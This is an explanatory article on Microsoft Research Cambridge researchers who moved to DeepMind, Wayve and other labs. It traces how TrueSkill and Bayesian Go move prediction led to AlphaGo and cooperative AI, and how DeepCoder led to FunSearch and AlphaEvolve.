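# Microsoft Research Cambridge alumni at DeepMind, Wayve and other AI labs

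## The Cambridge lab and the job market around it

Microsoft Research Cambridge, which opened in Cambridge, England, in July 1997, was Microsoft's first research lab outside the United States. It is close to the University of Cambridge but separate from it. The lab works across computer science, from programming languages to networking, and has done machine learning since its early days. Several of its researchers later took senior posts at organisations better known for AI. Thore Graepel and Pushmeet Kohli went to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014 and now runs as Google DeepMind. Jamie Shotton went to Wayve, a British self-driving company. Others went to Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI.

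Careers like these suggest, though less strongly than it might seem, that the lab did a lot to build British research on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems of their time. DeepMind was hiring all over Cambridge in those years, and some people who could call themselves alumni of the lab spent only a summer there.

### How the lab grew

The founding director was Roger Needham, a professor of computer systems and pro-vice-chancellor at the University of Cambridge. Microsoft committed £50 million over five years (Durham 1998, *View from the Fens Windows*) and told Needham to hire the best people and let them do what they were good at, so the lab's research subjects depended on whom he hired. Microsoft already had a neural networks group at its Redmond headquarters, and it advised Needham to enter that field only if he could hire one of two particular researchers. He hired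 one of them, Chris Bishop, a professor at Aston University in Birmingham. Bishop recalled in Microsoft's *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop* that he was already in Cambridge at the time, running a six-month programme on neural networks and machine learning.

Needham wanted no more than about 50 people, because a lab of that size can do without layers of management, but the lab soon outgrew that limit. It began with three researchers and had about 15 staff by mid-1998. Needham (2000), in *Microsoft Research*, reported 45 researchers, and Microsoft (2003) reported 75. By 2010 the lab employed more than 150 people, according to Digital Health's *Stay sharp* (2010).

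Andrew Herbert, a distributed systems researcher, took over in 2003 after Needham's death, and Microsoft Research dates his retirement to 2011. His successor was Andrew Blake, who had joined the computer vision group in 1999. Blake left to become the first director of the Alan Turing Institute, a data science institute with a £42 million government endowment, as Varsity's *Professor Andrew Blake to lead Alan Turing Institute* reported. Bishop then ran the lab from 2015 to 2022, when he founded a separate Microsoft team for AI in the natural sciences, according to his Microsoft Research profile, *Christopher Bishop*. Abigail Sellen succeeded him. The director in 2026 is Aditya Nori, who previously led the lab's Machine Intelligence area. Three of the six directors came to the job from machine learning or computer vision, although Microsoft had not set up the lab as an AI lab. The Machine Intelligence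 team is still recruiting. Microsoft Research's *Principal Research Manager/Senior Principal Research Manager* advertisement covers reasoning, AI agents and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

### Three groups and a common method

Most of the relevant moves trace back to three groups with overlapping membership. Ralf Herbrich and Graepel started in the Machine Learning and Perception group and left to lead a new Applied Games group, according to a Microsoft blogger who visited them. They had already developed TrueSkill, the algorithm that matches Xbox players of similar skill. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Ralf Herbrich* profile dates their leadership of Applied Games to 2006–2008, after which they widened it into the Online Services and Advertising group. That group worked on search and advertising. *Web-Scale Bayesian click-through rate prediction for sponsored search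 advertising* (Graepel, Quinonero-Candela and colleagues, 2010) describes its best-documented product, a system that estimated how likely a user of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was to click on an advert.

The Machine Learning and Perception group worked on a wide range of subjects. One member, John Winn, listed his interests as machine learning, machine vision and bioinformatics in his VideoLectures profile. The lab's vision researchers, including Shotton and Blake, did much of the work behind body tracking in Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing camera for the Xbox.

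A later group of researchers applied machine learning to computer programs. Microsoft Research says their project, Deep Program Understanding, aims to teach machines to understand complex algorithms. One part of the work was finding bugs in existing code, and the other was program synthesis, the automatic writing of a program that meets a stated requirement, such as a set of input-output examples. *DeepCoder* (2017) belongs to the second part, and Kohli co-wrote other papers in the project.

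Needham wrote in 2000 that statistics ran through much of the lab's work, and for the machine learning researchers this mostly meant Bayesian inference. A Bayesian holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Write $\theta$ for the unknown quantity and $D$ for the data. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

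The term $p(\theta)$ is the prior, the belief before seeing the data. The term $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of seeing the data if $\theta$ were the true value, and $p(D)$ scales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the updated belief.

Suppose an advert is equally likely to be good or poor, and that one viewer in ten clicks on a good advert but only one in fifty clicks on a poor one. The first viewer clicks. Since a click is five times as likely with a good advert, the probability that the advert is good rises to $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01)$, or about 83%. The second viewer does not click, which is only slightly more likely with a poor advert (98% against 90%), so the probability falls to about 82%. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next viewer, so the method suits data that arrive in a stream, such as clicks or game results.

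Bishop (2013), in *Model-based machine learning*, contrasts this with the usual approach, which picks a single best value for each parameter by minimising an error function. The Bayesian version keeps a whole distribution, which provides a measure of uncertainty. This helps most when data are scarce. With plenty of data, the distributions can become narrow and the two approaches can give similar answers. Bishop adds that how much data is "plenty" depends on the problem, since even a million labelled photographs may cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of object, position and lighting. The lab also built tools for the method, including Infer.NET, which automatically generates inference code from a model that the programmer describes in compact code.

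The method was common at the lab but not universal. Bishop's own example of successful *traditional* machine learning is Kinect, whose developers trained a set of decision trees on a million labelled depth images, fixed the parameters, and shipped identical copies to millions of users. Some researchers who left for DeepMind or Wayve may therefore not have had a Bayesian background.

### Who counts as an alumnus

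An alumnus is anyone who worked at the lab and left, but some alumni had much closer ties to it than others.

The case that the lab shaped its alumni is strongest for permanent staff, who typically spent years there, chose problems and built things with colleagues. But Needham's policy was to hire people who were already excellent, and Bishop held a university chair before he arrived. A distinguished later career is therefore partly evidence that the lab hired well rather than that it shaped the person.

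There are far more interns. Digital Health reported "hundreds of interns over the summer" in 2010, compared with the roughly 150 employees, so former interns would outnumber employees within a couple of years. An intern may write an important paper in a few months, but a list of "alumni at DeepMind" that mixed interns with staff would mostly measure how many good students passed through. Microsoft also launched an AI residency for UK graduates, another short-term position.

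Most of the PhD students Microsoft Research funded did not work at the Cambridge lab. Under a scheme that began in 2004, Microsoft Research has supported more than 430 students at 127 institutions in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The money goes through the university, where the student has an academic supervisor, and a researcher at the Cambridge lab co-supervises. A scholarship can therefore be a weak basis for calling someone a Microsoft alumnus. Tim Rocktäschel, for example, held one at University College London (UCL) and later led the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. But according to the University of Oxford's *Tim Rocktäschel* profile, he also held a Google fellowship during his PhD and spent the summer of 2015 as an intern at DeepMind. Microsoft, Google and UCL could all count him as an alumnus, though UCL probably has the strongest claim.

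Some staff moved to another part of Microsoft before leaving, or never left the company. Oliver Williams worked on Kinect's skeletal tracking and transferred to Microsoft's Silicon Valley lab. Filip Radlinski belonged to both Machine Learning and Perception and Online Services and Advertising before going to Bing in Vancouver, according to his VideoLectures profile. Herbrich said in a 2015 keynote at Berlin Buzzwords, a technology conference, that he was at Microsoft Research from 2000 to 2009, then spent two years elsewhere in Microsoft and a year at Facebook before joining Amazon. He therefore came to Facebook with two years of experience from outside the research lab. The more jobs someone has held, the harder it is to tell which of them shaped their later work. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a co-author of the click-prediction paper, held research positions at the Cambridge lab and joined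 OpenAI only after building up Facebook's applied machine learning team.

To judge whether the lab influenced someone's later work, it helps to know how long they were there, what they worked on, and whether they did anything recognisably similar afterwards, none of which a line on a CV establishes.

### The market for researchers

People have worried about losing researchers since the lab opened. In 1998 Durham called Microsoft's investment a small victory against the "brain drain" that had taken 10,000 University of Cambridge alumni to the United States. Two decades later the more immediate pull came from London. In *Oxford and Cambridge are losing AI researchers to DeepMind* (2016), Business Insider used LinkedIn profiles to identify more than a dozen AI researchers who had left the two universities for DeepMind in a couple of years. DeepMind had grown from 100 people to around 250 since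 Google bought it, so these researchers made up perhaps a tenth of that growth, or somewhat more if the LinkedIn search missed people. The director of a new AI research centre at the University of Cambridge complained about candidates who showed great interest in a project and then went to a technology company instead.

Microsoft responded around 2018 with a multimillion-pound programme at the University of Cambridge that paid for visiting researchers, postdocs, PhD students and interns. Microsoft Research's *News & features* page carries the coverage, including a headline about stopping the brain drain. Microsoft had itself been hiring from Oxford and Cambridge, so it was partly helping to replace researchers it had recruited. Bishop, then lab director, spoke in the same period of "a very competitive talent environment".

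By 2024 people were also moving from DeepMind to Microsoft, but not to its Cambridge lab. Microsoft AI, a new consumer products division under the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, announced a London hub that April. Microsoft said the hub would work on state-of-the-art language models and put Jordan Hoffmann, formerly of DeepMind, in charge. The announcement mentioned the Cambridge lab only as part of Microsoft's existing presence in the UK. Microsoft's decision to build this team in a new office under a DeepMind veteran counts against any strong claim about the Cambridge lab's place in frontier AI.

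Microsoft continued to hire from Google DeepMind. Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google*, described three recruits for a new Microsoft AI office in Zurich and two earlier ones for its health division. In July 2025, Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot*, put the total at around two dozen in recent months. That figure came from an anonymous source via CNBC, and it is unclear how many of the recruits worked in Britain.

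Many researchers have moved on from DeepMind. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* also cited unnamed industry analyses in which engineers were leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1, so the ratio deserves some caution. Start-ups were recruiting too, including Ineffable Intelligence, which has a $5 billion valuation and counts David Silver among its founders (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind, InstaDeep*). Graepel, who had worked at the Cambridge lab earlier in his career, left DeepMind that summer and launched a London company, Metis Reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Metis Reasoning*).

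How many of the Cambridge lab's own leavers joined this traffic is unclear. No count of where they went is readily found, from Microsoft or from anyone else. The nearest substitute is a list of former members that the machine learning group at the University of Cambridge publishes, with a later job for nearly all of them. It has 109 names:

| Later employer on the list | Former members | Share of 109 |
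|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 (one a student researcher) | 16% |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5% |
| Wayve | 1 (Amar Shah, as founder and chief executive) | 1% |

The list is partly out of date. It still names Candela as head of OpenAI's preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, but he has since left that post, as Obsolete reported in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Most people on the list came as students or postdocs and had to move on, so its percentages would not apply exactly to the lab's permanent staff, who could stay.

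Still, the list gives a rough baseline for a strong machine learning group in Cambridge with no special connection to DeepMind. About one former member in six went to DeepMind, more than three times as many as went to Microsoft. If people leaving the lab behaved similarly, a handful of them in senior DeepMind posts would be unremarkable, and the case for the lab's influence would have to rest on what they did after they arrived. The two groups also overlap. Candela is on the university's list, and so is Matej Balog, *DeepCoder*'s first author, who is one of the 17 at DeepMind. Separate tallies for the university and the lab would each include both of them.

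## Thore Graepel and the path from game rating to AGI research

Thore Graepel was on the Cambridge lab's permanent staff for about twelve years, so it had more chance to shape him than most alumni. His work there looks like preparation for what he did next. He rated game players and predicted moves in the board game Go at Microsoft, then helped build DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. Readers can use papers from both places to check how much of the earlier work went into the later work.

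Graepel's *About me* lists a 2001 PhD in machine learning from the Technical University of Berlin and postdoctoral posts in Zurich and London before he joined Microsoft Research Cambridge in 2003. He moved to DeepMind in 2015, and around 2021 to Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that studies how to rejuvenate cells, where he led computational science and machine learning. By October 2025 he was back at Google DeepMind, leading a team on "post-AGI futures", according to Norman and Hammond (2025) in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Graepel left again in summer 2026 to start Metis Reasoning.

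### How TrueSkill rates players

Before TrueSkill, the best-known way to rate players was the Elo system, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess in 1959. Elo gives each player one number. After a game, the winner's number goes up and the loser's goes down by the same amount, and the change is bigger if the result was a surprise. It handles only two players at a time, and a newcomer's rating stays provisional for 20 games or so. Neither feature suited Xbox Live, where eight people might play at once, often in teams, and newcomers needed fair matches quickly.

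*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, represents each player's possible skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$. A new player on Xbox Live starts with $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, so nearly all of the curve lies between 0 and 50.

Good players have bad days, so the model separates skill from performance. In each game a player performs somewhere around their skill, with random variation of standard deviation $\beta = 4.17$, and the better performance wins. If two players have known skills $s_1$ and $s_2$, the chance that player 1 wins is

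$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with a skill of 33 would beat one with a skill of 25 about 91% of the time.

After the game, TrueSkill applies Bayes' theorem to both curves. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so the system substitutes the bell curve with the same mean and variance, and that becomes the prior for the player's next game. Herbrich and colleagues state the update in a general form that covers any number of teams. For two players and no draws, with player 1 the winner, it reduces to this:

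$$c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2, \qquad t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{c}, \qquad v = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad w = v(v + t)$$

$$\mu_1 \leftarrow \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_2 \leftarrow \mu_2 - \frac{\sigma_2^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \sigma_i^2 \leftarrow \sigma_i^2\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c^2}\,w\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $v$ is large when the result was a surprise and close to zero when it was expected.

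Suppose two new players meet. Then $\sigma^2$ is about 69.4 for each and $\beta^2$ is about 17.4, so $c^2$ comes to 173.6 and $c$ to 13.18. The means are equal, so $t = 0$, which gives $v = 0.798$ and $w = 0.637$. The winner's mean rises by $(69.4 / 13.18) \times 0.798$, or about 4.2, to 29.2. The loser's falls by the same amount to 20.8. Each variance shrinks by a factor of 0.745, which takes both uncertainties from 8.33 down to 7.19. (TrueSkill also widens each curve slightly between games, in case the player has improved, but the effect here is too small to matter.)

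The changes are equal only because the two players' ratings were equally uncertain. If the newcomer had beaten an established player with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 2, the newcomer's mean would have risen to 30.3 and the established player's would have fallen only to 24.7. The main practical difference from Elo is that the size of the change depends on how uncertain each player's rating is.

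TrueSkill matches players who are likely to draw with each other. Herbrich and colleagues noted that these games also provide the most information about the players, because their results are unpredictable.

They tested the system on thousands of games from the trial version of the shooting game Halo 2. The error in the table is the share of teams that each system ranked in the wrong order before the game. The "close games" columns show each system's error on the fifth of games that the other system rated as most evenly matched.

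| Game type | Elo, all games | TrueSkill, all games | Elo, close games | TrueSkill, close games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, no teams | 32.1% | 30.8% | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| One against one | 33.2% | 32.4% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Four against four | 34.9% | 35.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Eight against eight | 39.5% | 38.2% | 44.1% | 29.9% |

Across all games, TrueSkill's gain over Elo was about one percentage point at best, but it was much larger in close games, which matter most for matchmaking. In four-against-four games, TrueSkill was slightly worse than Elo. Most of those games were capture the flag. TrueSkill assumes that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and Herbrich and colleagues suspected that this assumption fails in capture the flag.

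In team games, TrueSkill counts only the finishing order and ignores kills and captured flags. In *Ranking and Matchmaking*, Graepel and Herbrich (2006) explained that this was deliberate, because players who want a high rating will do whatever raises it. They warned that if captured flags were rewarded, everyone would rush for the flag and some would betray a teammate to get it. Microsoft later gave up some of this protection in TrueSkill 2, which uses individual scores. Microsoft Research says this makes it much faster at working out a new player's skill.

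The Bing ad-click predictor of 2010 used much the same method. It kept a bell curve for the weight of each feature that might affect a click, rather than for each player's skill, and updated the curves as users clicked or did not. Herbrich and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who both helped build it, later worked at Facebook, then at Amazon and OpenAI respectively. Their careers are decent evidence that large internet companies valued people who could run machine learning at scale, but weak evidence that Bayesian methods influenced frontier AI.

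Graepel's best-known work outside games is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, a 2013 study of Facebook data written with Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Altos Labs describes it in *Thore Graepel, PhD* as an early warning about privacy on social media. Graepel later sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, which promotes responsible use of AI.

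### Predicting expert moves in Go

Graepel's work in his two jobs overlapped most closely on Go. Players take turns to place stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a typical position offers about 250 legal moves. In 2006 the best programs played like weak amateurs, because there were too many moves to search and no good way to judge who was ahead.

In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006) tried to learn good moves from 181,000 professional games. Their program looked at the arrangement of stones around each point where an expert had played, using 14 window sizes, the largest covering the whole board. It kept the roughly 12 million patterns that appeared at least twice.

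The program then rated the patterns much as TrueSkill rates players. It represented each pattern's value with a bell curve and allowed for some random variation in each position. When an expert chose a move, the program treated that move's pattern as having beaten the patterns of all the other legal moves, and updated the curves.

On 4,400 games it had not trained on, the program ranked the expert's move first 34% of the time and in its top five 66% of the time. It did best in the opening, where large patterns recur from game to game, and worst in tactical fights, which require reading ahead. Go players who tried it rated it at a modest amateur level.

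Most of that accuracy seems to have come from the patterns and the number of games, and the TrueSkill-like model may not have contributed much. Stern and colleagues also tried a simpler model, which in effect counted how often experts played a pattern when it was available. It ranked moves about equally well, though the TrueSkill-like model assigned better probabilities.

Ten years later, AlphaGo also began by learning to predict expert moves. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. This was a large gain over the 2006 program's 34%, though the comparison is inexact because the earlier program was tested on professional games and the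 later one on games from the server. AlphaGo's network also worked without a stored library of patterns.

AlphaGo's developers copied the move-prediction network and had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it towards moves that won. This is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. The developers then used self-play to generate 30 million positions, each from a different game, and trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. Earlier Go programs had lacked this ability to judge positions.

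A tree search tied the parts together. At each position $s$ the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is how well the move has turned out in the search so far, $P$ is the probability the network gives it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. At first the search favours moves that look natural to an expert, but as the visits add up, the results matter more. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015.

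Stern and colleagues had proposed using their own system in almost exactly this way, to choose moves quickly for a tree search. Silver and colleagues found that the expert-move network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network, presumably because human experts consider a wider range of promising moves.

The AlphaGo paper's citations don't establish whether Graepel brought the idea with him. The paper cites the 2006 work as one of five earlier studies of expert-move prediction, but gives more prominence to another, Coulom's *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007), which it credits when describing how the strongest existing programs used predicted moves to narrow their search. Like the 2006 work, Coulom's study treated each expert move as a victory over the alternatives, and it reached 34.9% accuracy with only 652 training games. A third cited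 study, from 2015, used a deep network. Its four authors also co-wrote the AlphaGo paper, but Graepel was not among them.

The AlphaGo paper's contribution statement lists Graepel among those who designed the search, managed and advised on the project, and wrote the paper. It does not list him among the twelve who designed and trained the neural networks, the part of the project most like his work in Cambridge. Even without him, DeepMind would probably have built a network to predict expert moves, but it gained a senior researcher who had thought about computer Go for years and knew why it was hard.

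Graepel had worked on Go before he joined Microsoft in 2003. Herbrich, in *Computer Gaming*, lists a 2001 paper on machine learning in Go with Graepel as first author. The 2006 work was also partly the University of Cambridge's. David Stern, its first author, gave the university as his affiliation, and Stern (2005), in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, had presented the work as a member of a research group in the physics department. Microsoft's Cambridge lab contributed by employing two people who already cared about the problem and letting them keep working on it.

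DeepMind, too, soon moved away from predicting expert moves. In 2017 Graepel co-wrote *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which described a successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from self-play. Ulrich Paquet, another alumnus who went to DeepMind, studied what AlphaZero, a later self-play program, had learned about chess.

### From teams of players to collectives of agents

Graepel's longer-lasting interest is multi-agent learning, the training of several AI systems that act in the same environment, with or against one another. Some of this work also began early. Herbrich lists a 2004 paper, *Learning to Fight*, in which he, Graepel and Julian Gold used reinforcement learning to train a fighter in a commercial computer game. The fighter learned by playing against the game's built-in opponent, and different rewards made it more aggressive or more defensive. Its method is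 closer to DeepMind's later work than TrueSkill's is, though only one fighter was learning.

Fifteen years later Graepel returned to the game type that had given TrueSkill trouble, capture the flag. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), which he wrote with 17 co-authors, trained a population of agents to play it. Graepel's name comes last, a position that often goes to the senior researcher. Both projects deal with how individuals contribute to a team, but TrueSkill estimates the skill of existing players, whereas DeepMind's researchers were trying to produce good ones.

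In *About me*, which he wrote around 2020, Graepel gave three reasons for studying many agents at once. First, AI systems will need social skills to work with people and with each other. Second, many things that count as one intelligent agent, such as a company, are made of smaller agents. Third, human intelligence evolved amid competition and cooperation, so a world full of other learners might push artificial agents to keep improving. The third idea loosely parallels TrueSkill's matchmaking, since games between opponents of similar strength are the most informative, but Graepel does not draw the connection himself.

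His first reason became a research field, cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can learn to cooperate with one another and with people. Norman and Hammond credit Graepel as an author of two papers that launched the field, though they had some reason to be generous because they were announcing his appointment as a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds such research. Yoram Bachrach, who had also worked at the Cambridge lab, took up cooperative AI at DeepMind too. That two people from the same lab entered a small new field suggests their interest may have begun in Cambridge, but they could also have developed it as colleagues at DeepMind.

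The second reason reappears in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on how AI might develop after it reaches human level. The paper defines AGI as roughly matching the median human and sets a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). In virtually every field, an ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology.

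The paper describes four pathways from one to the other, which could operate at the same time:

- developers keep scaling up AGI with more computing power
- researchers find a new paradigm for building AI
- superintelligence emerges from large collectives of AI agents
- AI improves AI, which then improves it further

The case for collectives starts with how easily software can be copied. A trained AI can be duplicated along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share new experience far faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, it would grow 10 billion-fold, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI instances than there are people on Earth. They caution that the trend may not hold, and that more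 advanced systems may need much more computing power per copy.

A large number of copies would not automatically make a superintelligence, because they would also need to be organised well. Genewein and colleagues imagine collectives ranging from near-identical agents that constantly pool what they know to varied specialists that compete in something like a market. About six years earlier, Graepel had used the market economy as an example of an agent made of smaller agents, so the collective pathway fits his interests well. But he was one of 14 authors, and another, Joel Leibo, had also worked on the capture-the-flag paper, so Graepel was not the only person at DeepMind who could have brought the idea.

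## Pushmeet Kohli, the DeepCoder authors and algorithm discovery at DeepMind

Program search is a more direct test than Graepel's career because some of the same people worked on it at both Microsoft and DeepMind. Matej Balog and Sebastian Nowozin wrote *DeepCoder* at Microsoft in 2016 with three colleagues. Nine years later, both co-authored the paper on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. Pushmeet Kohli, who had worked with several of the DeepCoder authors, leads the DeepMind unit behind AlphaEvolve. The two systems share a basic plan, but most of what makes AlphaEvolve powerful did not come from DeepCoder.

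### How DeepCoder searched for programs

DeepCoder's task was program synthesis, finding a program that turns a few given inputs into the right outputs. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with length, so the obvious approach of trying every program, shortest first, soon becomes impractical.

Earlier in 2016, Kohli, three of the DeepCoder authors (Alexander Gaunt, Marc Brockschmidt and Daniel Tarlow) and three other researchers had tried a more ambitious approach. Their system, TerpreT, could represent an unknown program as adjustable numbers and tune them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Ordinary search worked better. Tuning also started from scratch on every problem, so solving one didn't help with the next. In *DeepCoder*, Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016) therefore kept the search and trained a neural network to guide it.

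They designed a small programming language with 34 functions. Some work alone, such as "sort". Others combine: "map" applies an operation to every number in a list, and "multiply by 4" is one of the operations it can apply. One of their example programs has four steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Input | −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11 |
| Keep only the negative numbers | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
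| Multiply each by 4 | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| Sort | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| Reverse | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

Someone who saw only the first and last lists could guess quite a lot about the program, because the numbers in the last list are all negative, divisible by 4 and sorted from highest to lowest. DeepCoder's network learned to use such clues. From five input-output examples, it estimated the probability that the program used each of the 34 functions. Training data took little effort to produce, because the researchers could generate programs automatically, discard the redundant ones and run the rest to get examples.

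The best use of these probabilities was "sort and add". The search begins with only the most likely functions and tries programs built from them. If none fits, it adds the next most likely function and starts again. The computer runs every candidate on all five examples, so a bad prediction slows the search but cannot make it accept a program that fails any of them.

To see why this might help, suppose that search time is proportional to $C^T$, where $C$ is the number of available functions and $T$ is the number of steps. The example program has four steps and needs six functions: filter, "less than zero", map, "multiply by 4", sort and reverse. With all 34 functions available, the count is

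$$34^4 = 1{,}336{,}336$$

and with only the right six it is

$$6^4 = 1{,}296$$

This thousandfold saving is idealised, because the six functions needed are not known in advance. If the search adds functions one at a time and the network ranks them perfectly, the total is $1^4 + 2^4 + \dots + 6^4 = 2{,}275$ programs. If the network ranks five useless functions above the last useful one, the search must go up to 11 functions and the total rises to 39,974, still about 33 times less than the full search. The formula also undercounts the programs, since each step must also specify which earlier result it uses. For three-step programs the formula gives about 39,000, but the real search space was about 2 million.

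Balog and colleagues measured the speedup on 500 three-step programs that were not in the network's training data. The table shows how many times faster each search solved a given share of the programs with the network than without it. The comparison is fair because the unaided searches also used each function's overall frequency.

| Search method | 20% solved | 40% solved | 60% solved |
|---|---|---|---|
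| Depth-first search | 15.2× | 3.9× | 2.9× |
| Sort and add | 62.2× | 54.6× | 31.5× |
| λ², an existing tool that combines search with deduction | 80.4× | 94.6× | 6.2× |

The gains are large, though well short of a thousandfold. Depth-first search probably benefited least because it explores everything that could follow one first step before trying another. A wrong first step therefore wastes a lot of time, and the network predicted only whether a function appeared, not where. The network also helped with five-step programs, of which there were around 10 billion, even though it was trained on programs with at most four steps.

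In 2016, neural networks were useful for guiding a search for programs but very poor at writing programs themselves. The researchers also tried having a network write the whole program one symbol at a time, without a conventional search. This needed a time limit of 292 seconds per problem to solve 20% of them, whereas the sort and add search needed 1.3 milliseconds with the network's help.

DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming competitions, such as finding the cost of the two cheapest paintings in a shop. Its language had no loops, and five examples with numbers as large as 256 probably revealed more about the program than a typical user's examples would. Balog and colleagues hoped that later versions would learn from generative models of code and use plain-language descriptions of the problem, both of which large language models later made possible.

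### From AlphaTensor to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's work on algorithm discovery grew out of its work on games. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli recalled that his colleagues wondered whether the kind of model that had mastered Go could find new algorithms. They started with matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly in graphics and in training neural networks. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only 49.

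AlphaTensor, the first result, treated the search for a better method as a single-player game, as Analytics India Magazine's *[Exclusive] Pushmeet Kohli On Solving Intelligence at DeepMind for Humanity & Science* describes. It reduced the number to 47, but only in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. It was also built for this one problem.

Kohli gave another reason for changing course. Google wanted better rules for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A network trained by trial and error might do this well, but engineers would struggle to debug it when something broke, so they preferred code they could read. FunSearch (2023) therefore searched for programs. A researcher wrote a template, a language model filled in a short function, and an evaluator ran the resulting program and scored it. Language models often make things up, but Kohli thought this could be an advantage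 here, since a few of the inventions were new ideas and the evaluator could pick them out. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg read FunSearch's program for one mathematical puzzle, the cap set problem, and found symmetries that nobody had noticed before.

AlphaEvolve removed the template. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

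1. It picks an earlier program from a database, plus a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores, and a language model proposes edits to the first one.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database. Later rounds build on the best programs but keep some variety, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

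AlphaEvolve used two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. The evaluator can save time by starting with easy tests and dropping the programs that fail them. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, whereas FunSearch had evolved at most 20 lines of Python. It also needs only thousands of suggestions instead of millions, and it improves with better language models, while FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

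AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods, starting from a standard optimiser and scoring each version by the fewest multiplications it could reach. After fifteen rounds of edits, the program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method that works recursively, by treating a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones, needed 49. Some known methods used fewer, but they don't work recursively. The new method does, so the saving compounds at each level of recursion. Two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices would take $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, or about 10% fewer.

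Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve also produced a readable scheduling rule for Google, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity across the company's data centres.

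By May 2026 the system was in wider use, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gives figures for about a dozen cases. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem in running electricity grids, it helped a neural network find workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the freight company FM Logistic used it to make its routes 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Google's chip designers now use AlphaEvolve routinely.

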